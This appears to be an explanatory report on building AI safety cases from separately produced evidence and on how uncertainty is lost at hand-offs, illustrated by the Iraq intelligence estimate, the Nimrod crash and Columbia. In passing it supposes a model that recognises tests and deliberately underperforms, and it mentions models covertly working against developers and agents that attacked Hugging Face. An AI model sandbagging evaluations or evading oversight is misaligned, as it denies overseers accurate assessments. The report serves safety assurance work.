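# Carrying uncertainty through safety cases built from separately produced evidence

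## Safety cases, their evidence and the uncertainty in them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Under an older style of regulation, a standard lists the tests and documents that a developer must produce. With a safety case, the developer must also explain why the evidence is enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, regards this explicit argument as the method's main novelty.

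Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, took up safety cases late. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions have departed from the original practice. In the older industries, a safety case grows with the system from the start of development until decommissioning, whereas most work on AI safety cases aims to justify the release of a finished model.

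### The parts of a case

Suppose that a company wants to release an AI model as a coding assistant. Its safety case, drawn as a diagram, has a single box at the top. This box holds the top claim, which is the conclusion of the whole argument: releasing the model as a coding assistant does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Three more claims, the subclaims, stand in a row underneath, with lines running up to the top:

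- The model gives attackers no meaningful help with known kinds of cyberattack, even with its safeguards switched off.
- The model cannot devise new kinds of cyberattack.
- The model, left alone with a coding task, does not attack systems outside that task.

The top claim and the subclaims on known and new attacks follow, in simpler words, a template from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which used it to try out ways of measuring confidence. This report adds the subclaim on attacks outside the task.

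Each subclaim rests on evidence in the form of observations, measurements or experiments. Using this evidence usually takes two steps. The first records what somebody measured, for instance that the model solved few of the attack tasks in a test. The second infers from the measurement a claim the argument can use, here that the model would give real attackers no meaningful help. Most of the room for error is in the second step.

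Another box, beside the lines that join the subclaims to the top claim, holds the sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the top claim follows from the subclaims. Here the condition is that the three subclaims cover every way the model could add to cyber risk. An assistant that filled its customers' software with security holes would break this condition, because all three subclaims could be true while the top claim was false. More generally, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that when an argument proceeds hazard by hazard, its sideclaim must be that the analysts found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination.

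The last box in the diagram is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might be wrong. In this example, the defeater is that the model recognised the tests as tests and performed worse than it can. The company can look for evidence against the defeater, change the model or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies, or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. Much of this vocabulary comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, under which the company may accept a defeater only after showing that the remaining risk is negligible.

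Authors disagree about how strongly each step of the argument must support its claim. Rushby in 2015 expected strong support, short of proof. Assurance 2.0 requires the subclaims and the sideclaim together to entail the claim above them. If they only suggest it, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. The stricter rule does not reduce the uncertainty, but it requires someone to write a vague doubt about a step into the diagram as a sideclaim, which other people can then attack, find evidence for or put a number on.

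Two notations for such diagrams are common, and they differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, emphasizes structure, so that a reader can understand the main argument from the diagram. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard, places more emphasis on the written justification for each step.

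### Chance, missing knowledge and confidence

Some of the uncertainty in a safety case is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance. For example, a model given the same attack task twenty times may succeed twice and fail in the other runs. The rest is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing whether the tasks resemble what real attackers do or whether the testers scored the runs correctly. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the number of sensors that fail during a mission as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, and whether the evidence for some property is conclusive as an example of epistemic uncertainty. The right kind of effort can reduce both, though never to zero. Two hundred more runs would give a better estimate of the model's success rate but would not show whether the tasks resemble real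 attacks.

Confidence is the assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that these figures are subjective judgements, even when they are based partly on test statistics, and prefer that several assessors reach them by consensus.

Some safety engineers distrust such figures because a number looks more exact than the judgement behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour careful use of numbers, give examples of both words and numbers misleading people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, different people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious worries about the O-ring seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of this uncertainty. In both cases, the problem arose partly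 when a judgement was passed from the people who made it to others.

### A probability inside the claim

Confidence in a claim is easy to mistake for a probability stated in the claim. Suppose a safety case claims that a reactor's protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The failure rate describes chance in the world, and the claim about it is either true or false. An assessor may be 0.95 confident that the claim is true, which leaves a 0.05 probability that the real rate is one in 1,000 or worse, perhaps because the testers chose demands unlike those of a real emergency. The case should include both the failure rate and the assessor's confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number in the claim "internal" and the confidence "external", and they suggest that one case could treat chance internally and missing knowledge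 externally.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, shows how the two can meet in a single calculation. He defines a fault so that a system without faults cannot fail. A failure therefore takes a fault in the system and a demand that brings the fault out:

probability of failure on a demand = probability of failure if the system is faulty × (1 − confidence that it is fault-free)

As Rushby reconstructs their practice, early nuclear regulators presumed that the system was faulty. This set their confidence that it had no faults to zero, so the testers had to show that even a faulty system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the regulators had granted a confidence of 0.9 that there were no faults, tests showing that a faulty system would fail less than once in 100 demands would have given the same result at much lower cost, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Rushby admits that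 he is simplifying, because a full treatment has to justify separating the belief about whether the system is faulty from the belief about how often it would fail if it were. The example still shows that a reader given only the figure of one in 1,000 cannot tell whether it rests on heavy testing or on lighter testing and considerable trust in the design.

Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure is very rare. American aviation guidance limits catastrophic failures to around one in a billion flight-hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that a single system would need about 115,000 years of testing to establish such a rate. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only even odds of another *n* without one. If the assessors start out 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, the same *n* hours make a further 10*n* without critical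 failure likely. The result therefore depends mostly on their confidence before the test, which has to come from design, review and analysis.

The top claim in the AI case contains no number, but "unacceptable risk" implies one, because risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can claim that the model poses no cyber risk at all, but confidence in such a strong claim may be low. The developer can instead claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is at most some percentage, which is weaker and easier to believe. They compare confidence with the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been wrong one time in 20, so a listener can be 95% confident in the forecast. The comparison clearly separates confidence in a claim from the probability stated in it, but it makes the confidence figure look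 easier to get than it is. A forecaster has hundreds of past forecasts to count, and nobody has a comparable record for safety cases about frontier models.

### Why the evidence comes from separate work

Rushby pointed out in 2015 that nobody can develop and manage a large safety case alone. He asked for ways to divide the work so that people working on one part need not know the internal details of another, while the case as a whole stays coherent.

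Evidence is divided partly because companies build on components from suppliers. They know less about a component than its maker does, and documentation is often weakest on how components fail. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that customers of frontier AI could use a safety case for the model as one component of their own case, but that developers do not currently make such cases available.

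Reviewers of a finished safety case also divide the work by specialist skill. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that they first read the case independently, to avoid groupthink, and then take separate work streams, such as checking the case against standards or going through the literature it cites.

Evidence is sometimes produced separately on purpose. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and for 33 of them the people doing the assurance must be independent of the developers. AI companies have begun to bring in outsiders for similar reasons. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether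 models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will run a pilot to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's length as six weeks.

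The terms of access differ between assessors. According to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026), Apollo will have four months, but OpenAI may withhold information from it for reasons such as security, and Transluce will see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Anyone who wants a single verdict from the four reports will have to combine findings based on different amounts of time and different access to the company. AI agents now produce some of this kind of evidence too. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents.

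Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case too far. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of a model's development affect one another and a safety case is valuable for examining the system as a whole. Their objection is a strong one against cases that assess only the parts. Separate work is still needed, because one team will rarely have all the skills and can never check its own work independently, but whoever combines the parts then has the difficult job of accounting for how they affect one another.

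The assembler is the person, team or model that puts the safety case together, and the producer of a piece of evidence is whoever makes it. A hand-off is the point at which a result passes from its producer to someone who will rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe two ways to include a subcase from elsewhere. The assembler can copy the entire argument into the main case and assess it there, or enter only its top claim, with the confidence that separate assessors reached. Entering only the claim saves a great deal of labour, but it leaves the reasons for that confidence out of the main case. It also assumes that the producer and the assembler interpret the claim the same way. An evaluation team may write "no meaningful help" with skilled attackers in mind, and an assembler may take it to cover beginners too.

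### Three results and one top claim

In the imaginary company, the evidence for each of the three subclaims comes from a different producer. The internal evaluation team tested the model on a range of known attack tasks with its safeguards off, and is 0.90 confident that the model gives attackers no meaningful help with such attacks. An outside evaluator had security specialists try to get the model to devise new kinds of attack, and reports being 0.85 confident that it cannot. An AI research agent read the logs of a trial in which the company's programmers used the assistant. It found no attack on any system outside the assigned tasks, and is 0.80 confident that the model does not make such attacks.

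The assembler, a member of the company's safety staff who took no part in this work, must decide how confident she can be that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. She has three subclaims, with a number and a short report for each. The argument holds only if all three subclaims and the sideclaim are true, and nobody has put a number on the sideclaim. If the model recognised the tests and held back, the results on known and new attacks could both be wrong for the same reason. Her answer will also depend on the rule she uses to work out confidence in the overall claim from confidence in the claims that support it.

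## How uncertainty is lost when evidence changes hands

The assembler can only account for doubts she is told about. Each of her three confidence figures came with a short report, which left out information that the people or AI agent producing the figure had. Some of that information would have lowered her confidence. This can happen even when no one lies and her arithmetic is correct.

Three official inquiries describe the process in detail. They examined American intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia that year, and the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006. Only the aircraft had a safety case, but in all three, people combined evidence from several places into one conclusion. Each inquiry followed a serious failure, and none examined comparable hand-offs that went well, so they can show how doubt disappears but cannot be used to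 estimate how often it does.

### A conclusion without its basis

James March and Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, described the most ordinary kind of loss in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on only the inference. The recipient cannot compare the inference with the evidence, so they must accept or reject it based on how much they trust the sender. March and Simon did not regard this as misconduct. No large organisation could work if everyone had to read all the evidence, and companies employ specialists partly so that other people can use their conclusions. But everyone else then treats the specialists' inferences as facts and reasons from them.

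Suppose two members of the imaginary company's evaluation team disagreed about whether the attack tasks were hard enough, and the team settled on a confidence of 0.90 as a compromise. The assembler reads that the model gives attackers no meaningful help, with a confidence of 0.90. She does not learn that the two members disagreed or what they disagreed about.

A well-documented case concerns Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories for biological weapons. In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint written judgement, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the Estimate with the reports behind it to see whether its judgements followed from the evidence. The committee left it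 to the inspectors then searching Iraq to determine whether the judgements were true. The inspectors later found no stockpiles.

The agencies had judged that all key parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active, and that most were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They based this mainly on the belief that Iraq had mobile production units. Most of the reports about the units came from one man, code-named Curveball, whom the American agencies had never been able to question directly. The American officers responsible for his case mostly translated and forwarded reports from the people who did question him. Analysts had no regular contact with his questioners, so they had little means of judging his reliability. The CIA also had information about the reliability of two of the main sources on the mobile units, but most biological weapons analysts outside the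 CIA never received it.

More doubt disappeared when the agencies wrote up their conclusions. They stated in the Estimate that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". According to the committee, the evidence showed that Iraq was technically able to make such weapons, that it was trying to buy materials with civilian and military uses, and that nobody knew whether it had destroyed all its old stocks. Analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq may have kept some. The committee complained that the agencies had presented their judgement as fact. The agencies did admit some uncertainty, but in places they did so in a way that made the threat look larger, for example by warning that they were probably seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts. The committee objected that the agencies lacked the information to tell whether Iraq was hiding its programmes or had let them go dormant.

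The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, concluded that government officials then dropped caveats and probabilities from their public statements that the intelligence assessments still contained. This is Carnegie's interpretation, not a finding of the committee. Applying March and Simon's term to the case is also an interpretation, though the case closely fits their description.

Experts sometimes have a respectable reason for leaving out their doubts. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, explains that some feel an explicit statement of uncertainty would convey more precision than they have. But the omission can itself mislead decision-makers, who then have to guess how strong the evidence is and may guess wrong.

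A reader can often detect absorption by checking whether a report gives the observations behind its claims. For example, "the model gives attackers no meaningful help" is an inference that might rest on "the model solved 3 of 60 tasks, and two of us thought the tasks too easy", which includes both a result and a concern about it. If a report contains only inferences, its author has probably absorbed some uncertainty, and the reader cannot tell how much.

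### Judgements built on other judgements

In the mobile laboratories case, analysts at least had a source's reports to work from, but the agencies' conclusions about chemical weapons rested largely on earlier conclusions. They judged that Iraq was producing chemical agent again and held up to 500 metric tons of it, much of it acquired within the past year. This rested largely on a judgement that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. That judgement rested largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.

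The committee called this "layering", which it defined as building an assessment mainly from previous judgements without substantial new reporting. The agencies did not make clear that their later judgements were based on earlier ones, so a reader of the Estimate got the impression of a growing weapons programme and could not see how little direct evidence there was.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let an analyst be 0.8 confident that the truck indicates weapons activity, 0.8 confident that, if it does, Iraq was moving weapons, and 0.8 confident that, if Iraq was moving weapons, it had renewed production. The probability that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. An analyst who takes the middle judgement as a fact and considers only the last step will report 0.8. (Iraq could have renewed production even if the truck meant nothing, so the true confidence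 might be higher than 0.51, but support for that would have to come from other evidence.)

The committee described layering as a legitimate and often useful way to connect reports, provided that analysts carry the accumulated uncertainty forward, and found that they had failed to do so in "a few significant instances". The Los Angeles Times' account of the report, *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, described layering simply as "a flawed methodology". The difference matters because safety cases build one judgement on another, so a rule against layering would forbid the whole method.

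The way the agencies worked made it easy to lose uncertainty. National Intelligence Estimates typically took three to six months. Officials began this one on 12 September 2002 and, to save time, started from the wording of existing papers. They circulated a first draft on 23 September, and the heads of the agencies approved the final text on 1 October. No panel of outside experts reviewed it. A senior official told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", since nobody held a different view. Even in normal times, the manager who approved an intelligence product often had not seen the raw reports behind it, and the work of well-established analysts was often edited but not reviewed for substance. Old conclusions could therefore be copied into a new document and read by people who had not seen the evidence behind them.

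When somebody did object, the objection could end up in a footnote. The main text of the Estimate said that Iraq's small unmanned aircraft were probably intended to deliver biological weapons. The US Air Force dissented in a footnote, saying that this was possible but other uses were more likely. The committee found that the footnote reflected the intelligence better. Another paper based only on the main text would have omitted the more accurate judgement.

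Better hand-offs would not have solved the whole problem. The committee also found that analysts shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. When United Nations inspectors visited a suspected biological weapons site in November 2002 and found no such work, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. Analysts who hold such a presumption have little doubt to pass on. The committee blamed poor analysis, management and information sharing, and found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations. Carnegie thought the speed at which the assessments changed in 2002 suggested causes beyond poor analysis.

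Evidence can also be layered when the diagram shows its parts side by side. Suppose the outside evaluator saved time by reading the internal team's results first and skipping new attacks that resembled known ones, because the internal team had found the model weak at the known attacks. The subclaim about new attacks would then depend on the subclaim about known attacks, but the assembler would see two separate findings.

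Someone who suspects layering can trace the references back to their sources. If they lead only to other assessments, and never to a test or an observation, the conclusion has less support than its place in the argument suggests. Comparing the verbs used at each layer can also help. In the chemical weapons case, the truck was a "possible indicator", Iraq "may have been" moving weapons, and by the top layer Iraq had renewed production. The wording became firmer at each step although very little new evidence had come in.

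### Open questions that everyone takes as settled

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan after fuel came into contact with a duct carrying very hot air. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Nimrod's safety case had been the best opportunity to find the danger, and that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

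Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of that safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. When BAE Systems handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, since hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both.

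Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems misled the project team and QinetiQ at the handover meetings in 2004 by letting them believe that it had finished the task properly. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many of them with only a vague recommendation for "further work". The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them, after sending somebody inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and categorised H73, which had been left open, as "Tolerable". This categorisation was wrong, but from the outside it looked like the result of an analysis.

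BAE Systems' concealment is the gravest of these findings, but it worked only because the two recipients did not check the company's work. Each had some excuse for relying on somebody else. The project team was dealing with the aircraft's manufacturer and had an independent adviser, and the adviser was supporting a customer with its own safety staff. Anyone who later saw the two signatures could have taken them for two checks of the manufacturer's work, although it had hardly been checked at all. Everyone involved also tended to assume the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork.

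According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber, the head of the project team, told the inquest into the deaths that there had been mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault. BAE Systems said after the review that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly right, because most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave could only rank the possible sources of the fuel, with an overflow during mid-air refuelling as the most likely and a leaking coupling second. But he had no doubt that the hot duct, the subject of H73, ignited the fuel.

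His later account of the case is less exact than the review. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the safety case had been "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturers and that 40% of the risks had not been properly closed off or mitigated. He did not mention the unclassified hazards or the phase that the Ministry of Defence carried out itself. Someone who knew only the speech would probably blame the manufacturer for the whole failure, although the Ministry's team called H73 tolerable.

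March and Simon's account does not fully explain the Nimrod case, because the people relying on the work had reports in which an attentive reader would have found the open hazards. Haddon-Cave complained in the speech that military safety cases in general were too long and obscure, and that they gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, makes the related criticism that a safety case is too often only a store of evidence, with no clear link from the evidence to the claim. A producer can therefore lose a doubt by passing on so much material that nobody finds it, as well as by passing on too little.

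The assembler in the imaginary company could make the same mistake in good faith. The outside evaluator ends its report by recommending another round of tests with more time for each attack. The evaluator expects the company to run them, the internal team thinks they were part of the evaluator's contract, and the assembler, having heard nothing more, assumes someone ran them and found no problems.

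A reader can look for signs of open items. One is the phrase "further work" without a name and a date. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, warns of another. Some diagrams claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated but refer the reader to a hazard log that shows a less simple position. Counting the entries still open in the log helps in such cases. For the Nimrod, this would have shown that two in five hazards were still open.

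### A result used outside its range

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod accident resembled other accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the foam had made a hole in the heat-resistant panels along the front edge of the wing.

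NASA knew about the impact while the shuttle was in orbit, and a team of engineers from the agency and its contractors had to estimate the damage. They used a program called Crater to predict how deeply the debris would penetrate the tiles that protected most of the wing's underside. Crater was based on tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches, and the piece of foam that hit the shuttle was hundreds of times larger.

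In some scenarios, Crater predicted that the foam would go through the full depth of the tile. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had tended to overestimate damage in earlier tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true of small debris, but the engineers had no tests showing that Crater would still overestimate damage from an object this large. They were therefore extrapolating both when they used the model and when they discounted its prediction. For the panels on the front edge, they had to extrapolate from tests that used ice projectiles.

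The engineers told managers on a slide that the flight conditions were significantly outside the test database, and they gave the two volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the foam and 3 for the test. But this was in small type at the bottom, under a title saying that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model overestimated damage. By the time the result reached the managers in charge of the mission, it had become a brief oral assurance that there was no danger to the flight. They did not pursue the engineers' requests for pictures of the wing, which might have replaced the extrapolation with an observation.

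Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information, made this criticism of the slide, and the Board printed his analysis in its report. The Board itself found that explanations and supporting information tend to be lost as engineers' results pass up through layers of management, and that a senior manager could have read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. Haddon-Cave later recommended that the military discourage PowerPoint because it leads people to watch when they should think. He said in his speech that the Nimrod safety case was signed during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Two disasters are weak evidence about presentation software, and the same caveat at the foot of a typed page might have had no more effect. It seems more likely that the caveat was overlooked because it was below a reassuring headline.

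Range is easier to check than most of the other things that can go wrong, because this often only requires comparing the conditions that produced a result with those in which someone wants to use it. In the imaginary company, the evaluation team may have given the model an hour for each attack task, while customers will let the assistant run for days. A report that describes only one of these sets of conditions gives reason for suspicion. So does a report that calls a method "conservative" without naming the cases in which anyone has tested that, since a method that erred on the safe side in every recorded case can still err on the dangerous side in the next.

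### A number without the knowledge behind it

Even careful producers who avoid all of these losses might pass on less than they know if they pass on a number. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, point out that a reader cannot tell from a number how somebody assigned it. To judge the number, the reader also needs to know its strength of knowledge, meaning how good the data, assumptions and understanding behind it are. An assembler who puts the number into a formula leaves this information out. The formula treats equal numbers the same even when the knowledge behind them differs in strength, and it becomes unclear how far anyone can trust the result.

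The outside evaluator's 0.85 could come from very different work. Twelve specialists may have spent six weeks trying and failing to get the model to devise new kinds of attack, then agreed on the figure. Or two specialists may have tried for an afternoon, disagreed about what their failure meant, and averaged their estimates. The assembler's calculation is the same either way, even though new evidence should affect the two figures differently. Another week of failed attempts would add little to what the twelve specialists already know, but it could change the other two's estimate considerably. A probability of 0.5 is the extreme case because it may reflect either knowledge that the odds are even or no knowledge at all.

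Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The evidence is a test in which the tool found about as many cracks as experts who looked at the same photographs. In the example, the test is sound and the people who ran it are trustworthy. But experts may find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person than when they look at photographs of it, and a hit rate from the test, however precise, doesn't reflect that possibility. Hafver and colleagues therefore leave the main claim uncertain, using a method that allows a third value besides true and false.

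The example is constructed, and the authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their method on real cases, so it supports the argument about numbers less directly than an accident report would. The Iraq Estimate provides some real evidence. A figure of 500 metric tons looks like a measurement, and a reader who saw only the figure could not have known that much of the argument traced back to a tanker truck. The committee discussed this as layering and made no separate finding about the number, but it is hard to believe that "an unknown quantity, if any" would have left the same impression.

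Someone who believes in plain probabilities could answer Hafver and colleagues that an assessor's confidence should already reflect all her doubts, including those about her data and assumptions. If her knowledge is weak, she should already have moved the figure towards 0.5, and mentioning the weakness again would count it twice. This reply is fair so long as one person makes all the judgements and remembers the reasons for them, but it works less well after a hand-off, because the recipient cannot tell whether the producer made the adjustment or which doubts it covered. She also cannot tell whether two producers made the same assumption. If they did, a single mistake could undermine both figures.

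Similar-looking figures from very different kinds of work are therefore a reason to ask questions. The assembler's three figures come from a set of attack tasks, a search for new kinds of attack and a reading of logs. They have the same form and apparent precision, so she could enter them in a formula in any order without noticing that they rest on different kinds of knowledge.

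## What to hand over with each result

A producer can prevent many of these losses by sending a few more lines with each result. In the imaginary company, the evaluation team could have sent the following with its figure of 0.90.

| Item | What the team writes | Why the assembler needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim and scope | The model gives skilled attackers no meaningful help with known attacks, with its safeguards off and one hour per task. | She can see that the claim does not cover beginners or longer sessions. |
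| Raw counts | The model solved 3 of 60 tasks, with one attempt at each. | She can redo the statistics and see how small the test was. |
| Interval | The success rate on such tasks is between 1.7% and 13.7% (95% interval). | She can see how much of the result might be luck. |
| Prior | Before the test, the team was 0.70 confident in the claim. | Without it, she might count a belief that several producers started with as several pieces of evidence. |
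| Assumptions | The tasks resemble real attacks, and the scoring program recognises every success. | She can check whether they hold for the planned use. |
| Shared data and tools | The outside evaluator used the same scoring program. | One fault in the program could spoil both results. |
| Open defeaters | Two members think the tasks are too easy. Nobody has checked whether the model recognised the tests. | Somebody must resolve these doubts or knowingly accept them. |
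| What would make the result lapse | A new version of the model, or a new tool for it to use. | She knows when to ask for another test. |

The interval accounts only for chance variation. Three successes in 60 tasks would not be surprising if the true success rate were anywhere between 1.7% and 13.7%. The 0.90 also depends on whether the tasks resemble real attacks and whether solving one task in 20 already counts as meaningful help.

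Assumptions are probably the hardest item to get right. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple example. If a protection system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, the testers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A system that failed exactly that often would have only about a 1% chance of passing them all, since 0.999 to the power 4,602 is about 0.01. But the calculation holds only if the testers noticed every failure and chose demands in the same proportions as in real use. An assessor who doubts either assumption must lower the 99%, and usually relies on expert judgement to decide how far.

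Producers also overlook assumptions. Graydon notes in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that software engineers asked to list the assumptions behind their software do not reliably name all of them, or even most. A producer's list will therefore have gaps, so it makes sense for anyone relying on the result to go through the list with the producer.

The team should name its defeaters and describe how it looked for them, because a tally of the open ones is not enough. Some researchers express confidence as the share of known defeaters that the developers have eliminated, such as three out of four. Graydon objects that this share means little unless the reader knows what the four were, or how thoroughly suitable people searched for others.

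The last item in the table is there because systems change after testing. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British professional network for safety engineers, includes the limits of a case's validity in what the case should communicate. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, goes further and writes thresholds into the agreement between parts of a case, so that engineers can compare them with operating data. The evaluation team could state, for instance, that its result lapses if more than 1% of customers' sessions run longer than an hour. A program could check that condition every day, whereas a person would have to notice changes in use and decide whether they were "significant".

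### The same percentage from different amounts of evidence

Suppose the company adds a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks, and a team reports that the filter blocked 98% of its test requests. The team may have counted 49 of 50 or 4,900 of 5,000. One common way to work out a 95% interval is Wilson's formula, in which *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96:

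(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a filter blocks 49 of 50 test requests, the interval for its block rate runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. If it blocks 4,900 of 5,000, the interval runs from 97.6% to 98.4%. The filter could therefore miss as many as 10.5% of requests based on the small test, but only 2.4% based on the large one. If the safety case needs a filter that misses no more than 5%, the large test supports it, while the small one is inconclusive.

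The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If a program produced the 5,000 requests by rewording 50 originals, they may amount to only 50 independent trials, and the true interval could be almost as wide as in the small test. The counts should therefore come with a sentence on how the team obtained the trials.

### Forms a result can take

The 98% is a *point estimate*. It is convenient because it fits into any formula, but the assembler cannot tell from it how large the test was. An *interval* also shows the uncertainty due to chance.

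A *bound with confidence* gives only the end of the range that matters for safety. If the filter blocked 49 of 50 requests, the team could say it is 95% confident that the filter blocks at least about 91%. This suits a safety case because it pairs a claim with the confidence in it. It leaves out how bad the filter might be if the claim is false, since the filter could then block 90% of requests or 20%.

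A *distribution* gives a degree of belief for every possible rate, including the bad cases. It is also the hardest form to obtain from people. Bishop and colleagues note that experts struggle to give even one or two points on a distribution. Graydon describes a study in which Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright asked twelve experts how likely a system's failure probability was to fall in each of six bands. After the experts compared views and revised their estimates, three doubters still gave the system a very high failure rate, and the averages of the other nine appear to have ranged over two or three powers of ten. An assembler who received only one combined average would not have known about the doubters.

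A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence separately from the conclusion. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the outside evaluator thinks its specialists had a 0.9 chance of finding nothing if the model cannot devise new attacks, and a 0.3 chance if it can. The ratio is 3, so the evidence triples whatever odds someone gave the claim beforehand. An assembler who started at even odds would move to 3 to 1, a confidence of 0.75. The evaluator reported 0.85, so it must have started at about 0.65. Bloomfield and Rushby use the logarithm of this ratio to judge whether evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Once they have accepted the evidence, they use the ordinary probability of the claim in their calculation.

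The ratio is the most useful form for combining results, but it requires the producer to estimate how often the test would miss a real danger, which many producers will not have measured. A distribution can be turned into a bound, an interval or a point estimate, but none of these can be turned back into the distribution. This is the main reason to send the raw counts, whichever form the producer prefers.

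### The chance that the argument is wrong

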